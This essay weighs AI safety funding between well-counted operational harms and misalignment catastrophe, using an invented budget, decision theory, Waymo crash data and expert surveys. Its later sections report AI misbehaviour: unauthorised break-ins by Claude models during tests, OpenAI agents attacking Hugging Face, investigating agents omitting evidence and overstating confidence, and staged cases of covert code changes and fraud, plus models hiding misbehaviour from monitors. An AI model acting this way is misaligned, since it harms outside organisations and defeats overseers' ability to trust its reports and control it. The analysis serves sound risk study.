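# Dividing AI safety effort between well-measured harms and catastrophic risks without frequency data

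## Stating the choice and the example budget

AI safety is the work of preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some of this work deals with faults that people already meet, such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation or a driverless car clipping a parked van. Other work deals with a disaster that has never happened, in which an advanced AI system pursues goals that nobody meant to give it and does enormous damage. Any organisation that funds AI safety has a limited budget and must decide how much to spend on each. This is hard because engineers can count the everyday faults and check whether spending reduces them, but the catastrophe has no observed rate.

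An *operational failure* is a harm from an AI system in ordinary use that happens often enough to be counted. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers intended. Much misalignment is minor, as when a model flatters users because flattery earned good ratings in training. A *misalignment catastrophe* is very large harm that an AI system causes by pursuing unintended goals.

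The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, makes nearly the same distinction. Its "malfunctions" category includes both reliability problems, such as fabricated information and flawed code, and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

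People disagree about whether well-measured harms and catastrophic risks belong in one budget. Many researchers and institutions describe AI safety as a concern with catastrophic risks from future systems, which leaves bias, privacy and misinformation to other fields. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues instead that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and that funders should judge every such project on its merits. If that is right, projects to reduce faulty outputs compete directly for money with alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The funder would still have to work out how to compare the two when the case for one can rest on counts of past harms and the case for the other rests mostly on arguments.

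### Who decides, and what they divide

An AI laboratory divides its staff, money and compute (time on the specialised chips that train and run its models). A regulator assigns inspectors and chooses which tests to require of firms. A philanthropic or public funder divides grants.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that splits its compute among customers, safety research and capability research (making models stronger). A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. In the baseline case, taking compute from customers early and using it for safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Starting from 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Both starting probabilities are inputs, and the model doesn't establish which is closer to the truth. Gan asks where extra safety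 compute should come from. Someone still has to decide which failures to spend it on, and the amount the laboratory sets aside limits that decision.

### What present spending shows

The best recent figures on compute come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026) covers, among other things, how the company allocates its chips. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). That share probably understates the safety effort, because Anthropic says safety research usually needs far less compute than training a leading model does (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

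Funders' spending is easier to trace. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, gave AI safety roughly $400 million in 2025 and may give about $1 billion in 2026; both figures are estimates from public information. The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research, holds more than £27 million, of which OpenAI is contributing about £5.6 million. It typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million. Organisations devoted to AI safety employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people in 2025, a little over half of them on technical work. That count is probably low because it excludes people who do safety research at organisations that do not describe themselves as devoted to AI safety.

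Spending on operational failures is harder to find, because firms tend to book it under engineering, quality control or customer support, but some figures on activity are available. Anthropic runs AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and a monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. In August 2026 the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about one action in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second monitor checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a human reviewer. A blocked action is not yet a harm, but these figures are *frequency data*, counts of how often an event occurred in a known number of comparable trials, miles or years, and a manager can see whether they rise or fall after a change.

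None of these figures separates operational spending from alignment spending, so a funder can't use them to find a typical split between the two. The 6% covers safety work of every kind, and the philanthropic totals include grants to counter deliberate misuse of AI.

### Risk, uncertainty and the urn

A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, that expresses how likely an event is. Some probabilities come from counting, and others state a degree of belief. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept. Someone who gives an event a probability of one third, for example, would bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 with probability one half, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $50. The calculation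 is the same whether the one half came from ten thousand trials or from a hunch, but economists have argued for a century over whether a decision-maker should treat the two alike.

The American economist Frank Knight started the argument by separating risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances, either from calculation or from past statistics. For example, a champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but the proportion that do is nearly constant, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like wages. Fire insurance does the same for buildings by pooling many owners. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. Operational failures resemble the bursting bottles because they can be counted, but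 there are no past misalignment catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

Knight did not think the distinction always changed what people do. He imagined a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. If the man had to bet, Knight thought, he would have to act as though the colours were equally likely.

Ellsberg reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that most people do something else. In his first test, Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn wins $100. Within either urn, people typically do not mind which colour they bet on. But most choose Urn II over Urn I when betting on red, and they also choose Urn II when betting on black. No probabilities fit both choices. The first implies that the probability of red in Urn I is below one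 half, and the second implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

The second test uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Ellsberg offered a choice between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
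| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very commonly prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Let b be the probability of black. Bet I wins with probability 1/3 and bet II with probability b, so the first preference requires b to be less than 1/3. Bet IV wins with probability 2/3. Bet III wins whenever the ball is not black, with probability 1 − b, so the second preference requires b to be more than 1/3, and no value of b satisfies both requirements.

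The pattern also breaks the "sure-thing principle", a rule central to the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with $100 added to each if the ball is yellow, and under Savage's rule, adding the same amount to both options should not reverse a preference.

Ellsberg collected these answers under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", although the economist John Chipman had run a nearly identical experiment with similar results. The experts' reactions are perhaps more informative than how many people gave each answer. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu obeyed the axioms. Howard Raiffa was tempted by the common answers, regretted it, and thought that people needed more practice in following the axioms. Others, including Savage himself, reconsidered their choices in light of the contradiction and kept them.

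The two camps disagree about whether those people were making a mistake. If they were, a funder should settle on a best single probability of catastrophe and treat it like the champagne maker's breakage rate. If they were not, a funder may reasonably act one way on a well-supported 0.3% and another way on a 0.3% with little behind it. Ellsberg took the second view. He called the quality that distinguishes the two cases "ambiguity" and said it depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when information is plentiful, if the information conflicts. It is also different from total ignorance. In the second test everyone knows that b lies between 0 and 2/3, but no value in that range stands out.

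In the urn example, everyone agrees on how drawing a ball works and what $100 is worth, and a sceptic could count the balls. *Deep uncertainty* covers more than unknown odds. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as the condition in which experts or the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the model of how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Misalignment meets all three criteria because researchers disagree about how a dangerous goal would arise in a trained system, how likely that is, and what value to assign to the result.

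RAND, an American research institute, has developed methods for such problems. In a June 2023 interview, Schneider and Hauser's *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*, RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny gave the timing of AI capabilities as an example of a quantity on which researchers disagree. He suggested looking for measures that would help whichever forecast proved right, such as safety testing, laboratory security and safety research. The advice is sensible, but a funder who accepts all of it still has to decide how much to spend on each measure.

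### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They add that some risks now have solid data behind them, while the evidence for others comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

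The dilemma is mild for operational failures, because a regulator who waits a year gets a year of incident counts, although those incidents also do harm. For a misalignment catastrophe, waiting may bring better experiments and theory, but only the catastrophe itself would settle the matter. An organisation can recover from wasting a year of alignment funding, but it may not recover from a catastrophe that the funding might have prevented. That asymmetry does not by itself justify spending heavily on alignment, since appealing without limit to "it might be irreversible" would justify any sum. We need numbers to compare what early action costs with what it might achieve.

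### The example budget

All figures in this example budget are invented. A funder has $100 million for one year and must split it between operational spending and alignment spending. Each $1 million of operational spending averts $3 million of harm. Within the example, this figure is reliable because it is based on frequency data.

A misalignment catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and its annual probability is p. Each $1 million of alignment spending lowers p by one ten-thousandth of itself, so that a p of 1% would become 0.9999%. The expected harm averted is the cost of the catastrophe multiplied by the fall in its probability:

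$10 trillion × p × 1/10,000 = 1,000 × p million dollars,

with p written as a fraction. The two uses of money are equal when 1,000 × p = 3, which gives p = 0.003, or 0.3%. Above that point a million dollars averts more expected harm in alignment, and below it more in operations. The funder does not know which side of the point the truth is on. All that anyone can establish is that p lies between 0.01% and 2%.

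| Annual probability p | Expected yearly cost of catastrophe | Harm averted by $1m of alignment spending | Harm averted by $1m of operational spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $0.1 million | $3 million |
| 0.3% | $30 billion | $3 million | $3 million |
| 2% | $200 billion | $20 million | $3 million |

Alignment spending does a thirtieth as much good as operational spending at the low end of the range and nearly seven times as much at the high end. If the funder responds to the evidence dilemma by acting early, each $1 million it moves to alignment leaves in place $3 million of harm that it could have averted with confidence. The example also assumes that money has only a small effect on p, since spending the whole $100 million on alignment would lower a p of 2% only to 1.98%.

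In the interview with Schneider and Hauser, Matheny put the economic damage of COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. The example's $10 trillion therefore represents the cost of a disaster that most people would survive. It leaves out human extinction and the value of the future generations who would never live. Counting those losses requires a larger figure, which lowers the break-even point in proportion, to 0.03% at $100 trillion. Some people would refuse to put a price on extinction at all, which is the disagreement over values in RAND's definition.

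Returns in the example are also constant, so the hundredth million buys as much as the first. Real programmes run out of good projects and qualified staff, and these diminishing returns usually favour a mixed budget. The example also leaves out measures that reduce both kinds of harm, such as a monitor that catches everyday errors and would also catch a system working against its operators. It counts benefits in a single year, although research findings last longer. It treats only p as unknown, but a real funder would have nearly as much trouble defending the one ten-thousandth, since nobody can measure how much a grant lowers the probability of an event that has never happened.

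## Sorting the evidence on each kind of failure

A funder filling in a budget like the invented one needs three figures for each kind of failure: how likely it is, how much harm it does, and how much of that harm a million dollars would prevent. Real evidence divides less neatly than in the example, which treats the operational figures as reliable and p as unknown. A few operational harms have excellent data, but many have little more than news reports, and the evidence on misalignment includes some counts as well as opinions and arguments.

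### Crashes per million miles

Driverless cars probably supply the best frequency data on any AI system. US rules require their operators to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury or an airbag goes off, and the operators know how far their cars have driven. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in about 180 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,020, or 3.77 per million miles, so the driverless rate is 82% lower.

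The size of the reduction depends on how Waymo made the comparison. The US road safety agency estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction the reduction would be about three quarters. Waymo also weighted the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counted crashes regardless of who was at fault, which avoids disputes about blame.

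An outside study largely supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, the driverless rate was higher. Waymo's own figures for Austin show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, but they cover later miles and leave out crashes that only damage property, so both results can be right. Both results provide little evidence about other kinds of road, because the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

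Even these data are sparser for more severe harms. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. With 180 events, the true rate is probably within about 15% of the observed one. With three, the expected number over the same distance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The reduction is still convincing because 58 is far outside that range, but the data would provide almost no evidence about whether a software update had made serious crashes rarer.

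Fabricated legal citations are another harm that researchers have measured. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools and checked the answers by hand. The tools gave false or falsely sourced information in roughly 17% to 33% of cases. Those versions are now long out of date, but anyone can repeat the test on new ones. The method's weakness is that it counts wrong answers rather than harms. A false citation takes ten minutes of a lawyer's time if she checks it, but may lead to a fine and damage her client's case if she files it. To estimate the harm in money from the error rate, a funder would need to know how often users catch the mistakes.

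### Reports without a denominator

Most AI harms become known through individual reports. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, and by the end of 2025 it included hundreds of cases. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI over that period, so we can't calculate from the list how often this happens. If the list doubled in a year, the reason might be worse tools, more lawyers using them, or judges checking filings more closely.

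General incident databases have this problem on a larger scale. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, contains reports of alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems, with reports of the same event grouped into one incident. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover, so they are more likely to include a chatbot's embarrassing outburst at a famous company than a loan refusal that the applicant never learned was made by an algorithm. A rising count is therefore weak evidence that harm is rising, and a low count for one type of harm is even weaker evidence that it is rare.

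The cause of a failure is often disputed too. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly. Federal investigators concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor safety practices contributed. A database can record this as one death involving AI, but a funder also needs to know whether better software, a device to keep the driver alert or better management would have saved her, and can't learn that from the count.

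So a failure can be "operational" and still lack good numbers. The example's reliable return of $3 million per million dollars fits something like the driverless-car case. A funder working from an incident database would have to put a wide range around that figure as well.

### What a quiet record proves

No misalignment catastrophe has happened. How much comfort to take from this depends on how many chances there have been for one to happen.

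Suppose that each of n independent trials carries the same unknown chance q of disaster. The chance that all n pass without one is (1 − q)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

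Waymo's cars have had no serious-injury crash in Los Angeles in 67.1 million miles, which puts their true rate below about 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles. The rate for human drivers there is 0.15, so the clean record is good evidence that the cars are safer. Waymo also has a clean record in Atlanta, but over only 8.6 million miles. The bound there is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so on that evidence alone the cars could be worse than human drivers and have been lucky so far.

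For the annual chance of a catastrophe, p, each year is one trial, so there are very few trials. Five years without a catastrophe give a 95% upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. This is the highest annual chance that five quiet years cannot rule out, not an estimate of the risk. The example budget's range for p stops at 2%, and it would take 149 quiet years to establish even that ceiling from the record alone. Showing that p is below the break-even point of 0.3% would take about a thousand.

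Dividing the period more finely doesn't change the annual bound. Five years contain 1,826 days, which gives a daily bound of about 0.16%, but compounding that over 365 days gives 45% a year again. The same is true of counting conversations or tasks, as long as the number per year stays constant.

Five quiet years also do little to distinguish between the possibilities the funder cares about. They would have a 90% chance of occurring if p were 2%, and a 99.95% chance if p were 0.01%. Someone who began by giving each of those values a 50% probability should now give the higher one 47.5%.

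All of this assumes that the trials are comparable, but AI systems from different years are not. A system that cannot carry out long plans poses no danger from long-range planning, so a decade of harmless operation would show nothing about a successor that can. Software for driverless cars also changes, but it keeps doing the same job on the same streets. Crash counts would soon show if it got worse, whereas the first clear sign of a growing catastrophic risk might be the catastrophe itself.

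### What experts expect

Funders can ask experts about events that nobody can count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. The panel of 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations", the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. All 24 risks were rated above 5%.

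A 10% chance over five years, spread evenly, is about 2.1% a year, just above the top of the example's range. But the study uses a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, starting at outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A $100 billion loss is a hundredth of the example's $10 trillion. If a million dollars cut the chance of such a loss by a ten-thousandth of its value, it would avert about $0.2 million of expected harm, compared with $3 million for operational spending. The definition of "catastrophic" can therefore matter as much as the percentage.

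Surveys about extinction set a far higher threshold for harm, and their answers vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, surveyed beforehand, gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The organisers adapted the question from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, which probably explains much of the gap. The organisers had also added a remark about AI developing "unimpeded" and offered ranges to tick, whereas the researchers had typed in a number. The two surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time.

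Wording affected the answers even within the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI causing these outcomes in any way, even though the narrower possibility can't be more likely than the broader one. The likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture. Whatever the reason, a method whose results can double when the question narrows is poorly suited to distinguishing a 0.2% risk from a 0.4% one.

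Individual experts are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the people listed were estimating the chance of extinction, and others the chance of a permanent loss of human control.

Suppose a funder takes the mean from the 2023 survey's question about the next hundred years, which was 14.4%. Spread evenly over the century, that risk is 0.16% a year, below the example's break-even point. Concentrated in the next twenty years, it is 0.77% a year, well above that point. The survey data don't show which timing is more likely, and the break-even point would itself be lower for outcomes as bad as extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave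 at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. A funder who ignored p would therefore be disregarding the judgment of many specialists who put the risk well above zero. But none of them has a track record on this kind of question, because no such event has ever happened.

### Misbehaviour and near misses

Real misbehaviour by AI systems has one advantage over opinion as evidence, which is that it happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems. All four occurred during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

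The rate of these incidents depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or about 21 per million. It later found the fourth in a batch of transcripts that the search had missed. It then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which makes the rate 0.008 per million. Both rates are correct, but they differ by a factor of about 2,500 because the wider pool includes many transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to break into anything. A useful rate would count only the occasions on which a model could have done so, and it would still describe break-ins during tests, which are far less severe than a catastrophe.

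The incidents also do not belong to only one side of the budget. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them and a similar case reported by the UK AI Security Institute to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better-built test environments would have prevented the four cases in Anthropic's assessment whatever the models' motives, though the models might also have noticed that the targets were real and stopped if they had been better aligned.

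In a much larger incident, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from two research organisations, Redwood Research and METR, estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). It is unclear whether to count this as one event or 700, because the agents were coordinating and so were not independent trials. The AI agents that helped the investigators read the records repeatedly left out evidence and expressed too much confidence, and major findings emerged only after OpenAI handed over more complete data.

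Researchers also stage situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. The experimenters chose the scenarios for what they might reveal, so the rate of misbehaviour in them doesn't indicate the rate in ordinary use. The tests could also understate misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

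Engineers in other fields forecast accidents from near misses. An airline regulator, for example, has years of records on both near misses and crashes, so it can estimate the ratio of one to the other. Nobody can work out that ratio for misaligned AI. Still, the incidents make it hard to argue that misaligned behaviour is purely theoretical, and they should move a funder away from the lowest values of p, though how far is a matter of judgement.

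### Arguing from parts

When engineers cannot test a whole system to destruction, they break the possible disaster into steps and reason about each one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment. It covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, including an unreleased one called Model 2, and focuses on eight routes to disaster, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

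Anthropic sorts misalignment into a known type and two unknown ones. Pervasive misalignment would show up across a wide range of situations, so tests would probably run into it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular circumstances that tests might never reproduce. For each type, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

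Anthropic then argues for a verbal rating of most of the factors. For the context-dependent type it rates the first two factors together.

| Type of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated jointly with harm | Low, counting probability and harm together | Low |

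Two further claims address the remaining possibilities: that the eight routes cover enough of the danger, and that the risk of someone deliberately building in misalignment is low.

Splitting the problem up is useful because it lets critics challenge a particular factor. In practice, much of the argument depends on the premise that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to evade the checks meant to catch them. The absence of catastrophic findings from monitors and tests is reassuring if the models cannot hide misbehaviour, but much less so if they can, in which case several factors rise at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic accepts this dependence.

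Multiplying the three factors can understate the risk if they all depend on the same uncertain premise. In an invented example, each factor is 10%, so the product is 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the models can hide what they do, and each factor is 50% in that case, the product in that case is 12.5%. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 12.5%, or about 0.7%, which is seven times the original figure. If these were annual probabilities in the example budget, p would rise from well below the break-even point of 0.3% to well above it.

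In August Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Its report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" in August, but it raised the rating because recent security incidents had made it less certain of them. Its confidence in its reasoning fell while its central estimate hardly moved, which is ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense. Anthropic also retroactively changed its February rating to "low".

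Mowshowitz agrees that catastrophe in the near term is unlikely but would lean towards "medium". He expected stronger arguments, and reading these left him slightly less confident that the risk is low. One of his objections is that context-dependent misalignment might appear only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it, in which case no test would find it. He also doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour, since the company found the break-ins only when the events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective search. His most awkward point for a funder is that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", so "low" could describe a p on either side of 0.3%.

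In October METR, which evaluates AI models and the companies' claims about them, published a short outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mostly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

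Jurkovic and colleagues agree that the risk is low, on the grounds that the models are not yet capable enough. That reason matters more to a budget than the agreement does, because the risk will stay low only until the models become capable enough. The rating therefore describes the models of July 2026 and is poor evidence about p for a funder whose grants will produce results in 2028.

Outsiders also have trouble checking such arguments. METR's evaluators had far more access when they studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk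 Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk from automated R&D, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the underlying science is too young for anyone to audit in the usual sense. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on them. She argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. For now, a structured argument is most useful for showing which premise a funder is relying on, but it cannot yet put a number on the risk.

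### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how catastrophe could build up from everyday failures instead of arriving as a single, separate event. Manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, lost jobs and loss of trust could each do moderate damage and weaken the institutions that would normally repair it, until some ordinary shock caused a collapse. None of these failures need look catastrophic on its own, and an incident database would list them as unrelated entries. The Delphi panel's estimates give the idea some support. Even with mitigations, the panel put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10% for inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and the centralisation of power, which mostly build up gradually.

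If Kasirzadeh is right, operational spending is worth more than the harms it visibly prevents. Suppose that accumulated failures could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe with annual probability a, and that each $1 million of operational spending reduces a by one ten-thousandth of its value. Each $1 million then averts $3 million of harm plus a × $1 billion, and the break-even value of p rises from 0.3% to 0.3% plus a. If a were 0.5%, alignment spending would be the better use of money only if p were above 0.8%.

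There are good reasons for caution about a. Slow harms leave time for courts, voters and competitors to respond, and societies have absorbed many damaging technologies without collapsing. Nobody has frequency data for either a or p, so the accumulation view raises the value of operational spending by adding a guess to a measurement. Fixing faults may also be the wrong remedy. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over economies and governments because AI systems do human work well. Making those systems more reliable might speed up that loss. A funder persuaded by the accumulation view would probably choose operational projects that protect institutions, and would have much less reason to raise the whole operational budget.

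For almost every kind of harm, the scarcest evidence is on how much a remedy would help. Waymo's data show how its cars compare with human drivers, but not how many crashes another million dollars of safety engineering would prevent. The experts' view of "pragmatic mitigations" is a guess about a package of policies with no cost estimate. Funders of alignment research can measure only its effect on how a model behaves in tests.

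| Kind of failure | Probability | Size of harm | Effectiveness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car injuries | Measured: 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, on mapped city streets | Well known for common injuries; few serious cases to learn from | Measurable by comparing crash rates before and after a change, given enough miles |
| Fabricated legal citations | Measured for particular tools, but results date quickly | Depends on how often users catch the error, which is poorly known | Repeat tests show whether errors fall; the effect on harm is less clear |
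| Harms known mainly from incident databases | Unknown, for want of a denominator | Known case by case, often from press reports | Hard to judge, because counts also move with use and reporting |
| Catastrophe from accumulated harms | No frequency data; expert judgement only | Potentially very large; depends on how the harms interact | Unknown; some operational projects may help and others may not |
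| Misalignment catastrophe | No frequency data; expert estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%; rated "low" by Anthropic for its July 2026 models | Very large by definition; $10 trillion in the example budget | Measurable for behaviour in tests; unknown for the catastrophe itself |

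## Computing the split by expected value

A funder who lacks good evidence for part of the calculation can use best guesses instead. For each use of the money, the funder multiplies the probability of the harm by its size and by the fraction that another million dollars would prevent. The next million goes wherever that product is largest. If returns fall as one kind of work receives more money, the funder switches once the other kind would prevent more expected harm per dollar, and ends with a split at which the last million would prevent the same expected harm in either kind of work.

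This method gives a guess the same weight as a measurement. In the example budget, a funder whose best guess for p is 1% expects $1 million of alignment spending to avert $10 million of harm, and prefers that to the well-measured $3 million averted by operational spending.

### Why settle on one number

Funders who make each decision separately can end up with less benefit than the same money could have bought. Suppose a foundation has two committees with $1 million each. The first chooses an ordinary alignment project over an operational one, which makes sense only if p is above 0.3%. The second chooses an operational project over an alignment project twice as effective as the first committee's, which makes sense only if p is below 0.15%. No value of p fits both decisions. If each committee had made the opposite choice, the foundation would have had the same operational benefit and twice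 the alignment benefit.

Several theorems generalise the point. In the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing between gambles with known odds. They assumed, among other things, that the person can rank any two gambles, that the rankings never run in a circle, and that mixing both gambles with the same third one does not reverse their order. They proved that such a person acts as if maximising expected utility, where utility is some measure of how good each outcome is. Savage extended the result to gambles with unknown odds, showing that anyone who meets his conditions acts as if they had given every event a single probability.

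One of Savage's conditions is the sure-thing principle, which people violate when they give the common answers to Ellsberg's urn questions. His theorem therefore has little force for someone who has thought about that principle and rejected it. The foundation could also have avoided its mistake by having its two committees talk to each other, without choosing a value for p.

A more practical argument is that every budget implies something about p. A regulator that refuses to estimate p and spends everything on operational failures acts the same as it would if it believed p was below 0.3%. Calculating that break-even figure gives critics a claim they can compare with the evidence. It does not show that the regulator holds that belief, or that the evidence favors any one value in the range over the others.

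### The example budget

With constant returns, the method puts the whole $100 million on one side, because the side that averts more harm per dollar at the start still does at the end. The funder needs only the mean of p to choose the side, because the harm averted is proportional to p. A funder who gives 0.1% and 1.9% equal chances should therefore act like one who is sure that p is 1%.

The mean depends on how the funder spreads belief over the range from 0.01% to 2%. A uniform spread gives equal chances to intervals of equal width, so p is about as likely to lie between 1% and 2% as below 1%. The mean is then 1.0%, well above break-even. A log-uniform spread gives equal chances to equal ratios, so p is as likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%. It suits someone who is unsure of the order of magnitude. For a range from a to b, its mean is

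(b − a) / ln(b/a) = (2% − 0.01%) / ln 200 = 0.38%.

This also favours alignment, but only just. The median of p is 0.14%, less than half the break-even figure, and the funder thinks there is a 64% chance that operational spending is the better use of money. Alignment still has the higher expected value because it does much more good when p is high. The funder sees only a 13% chance that p is above 1%, but those values contribute half the mean.

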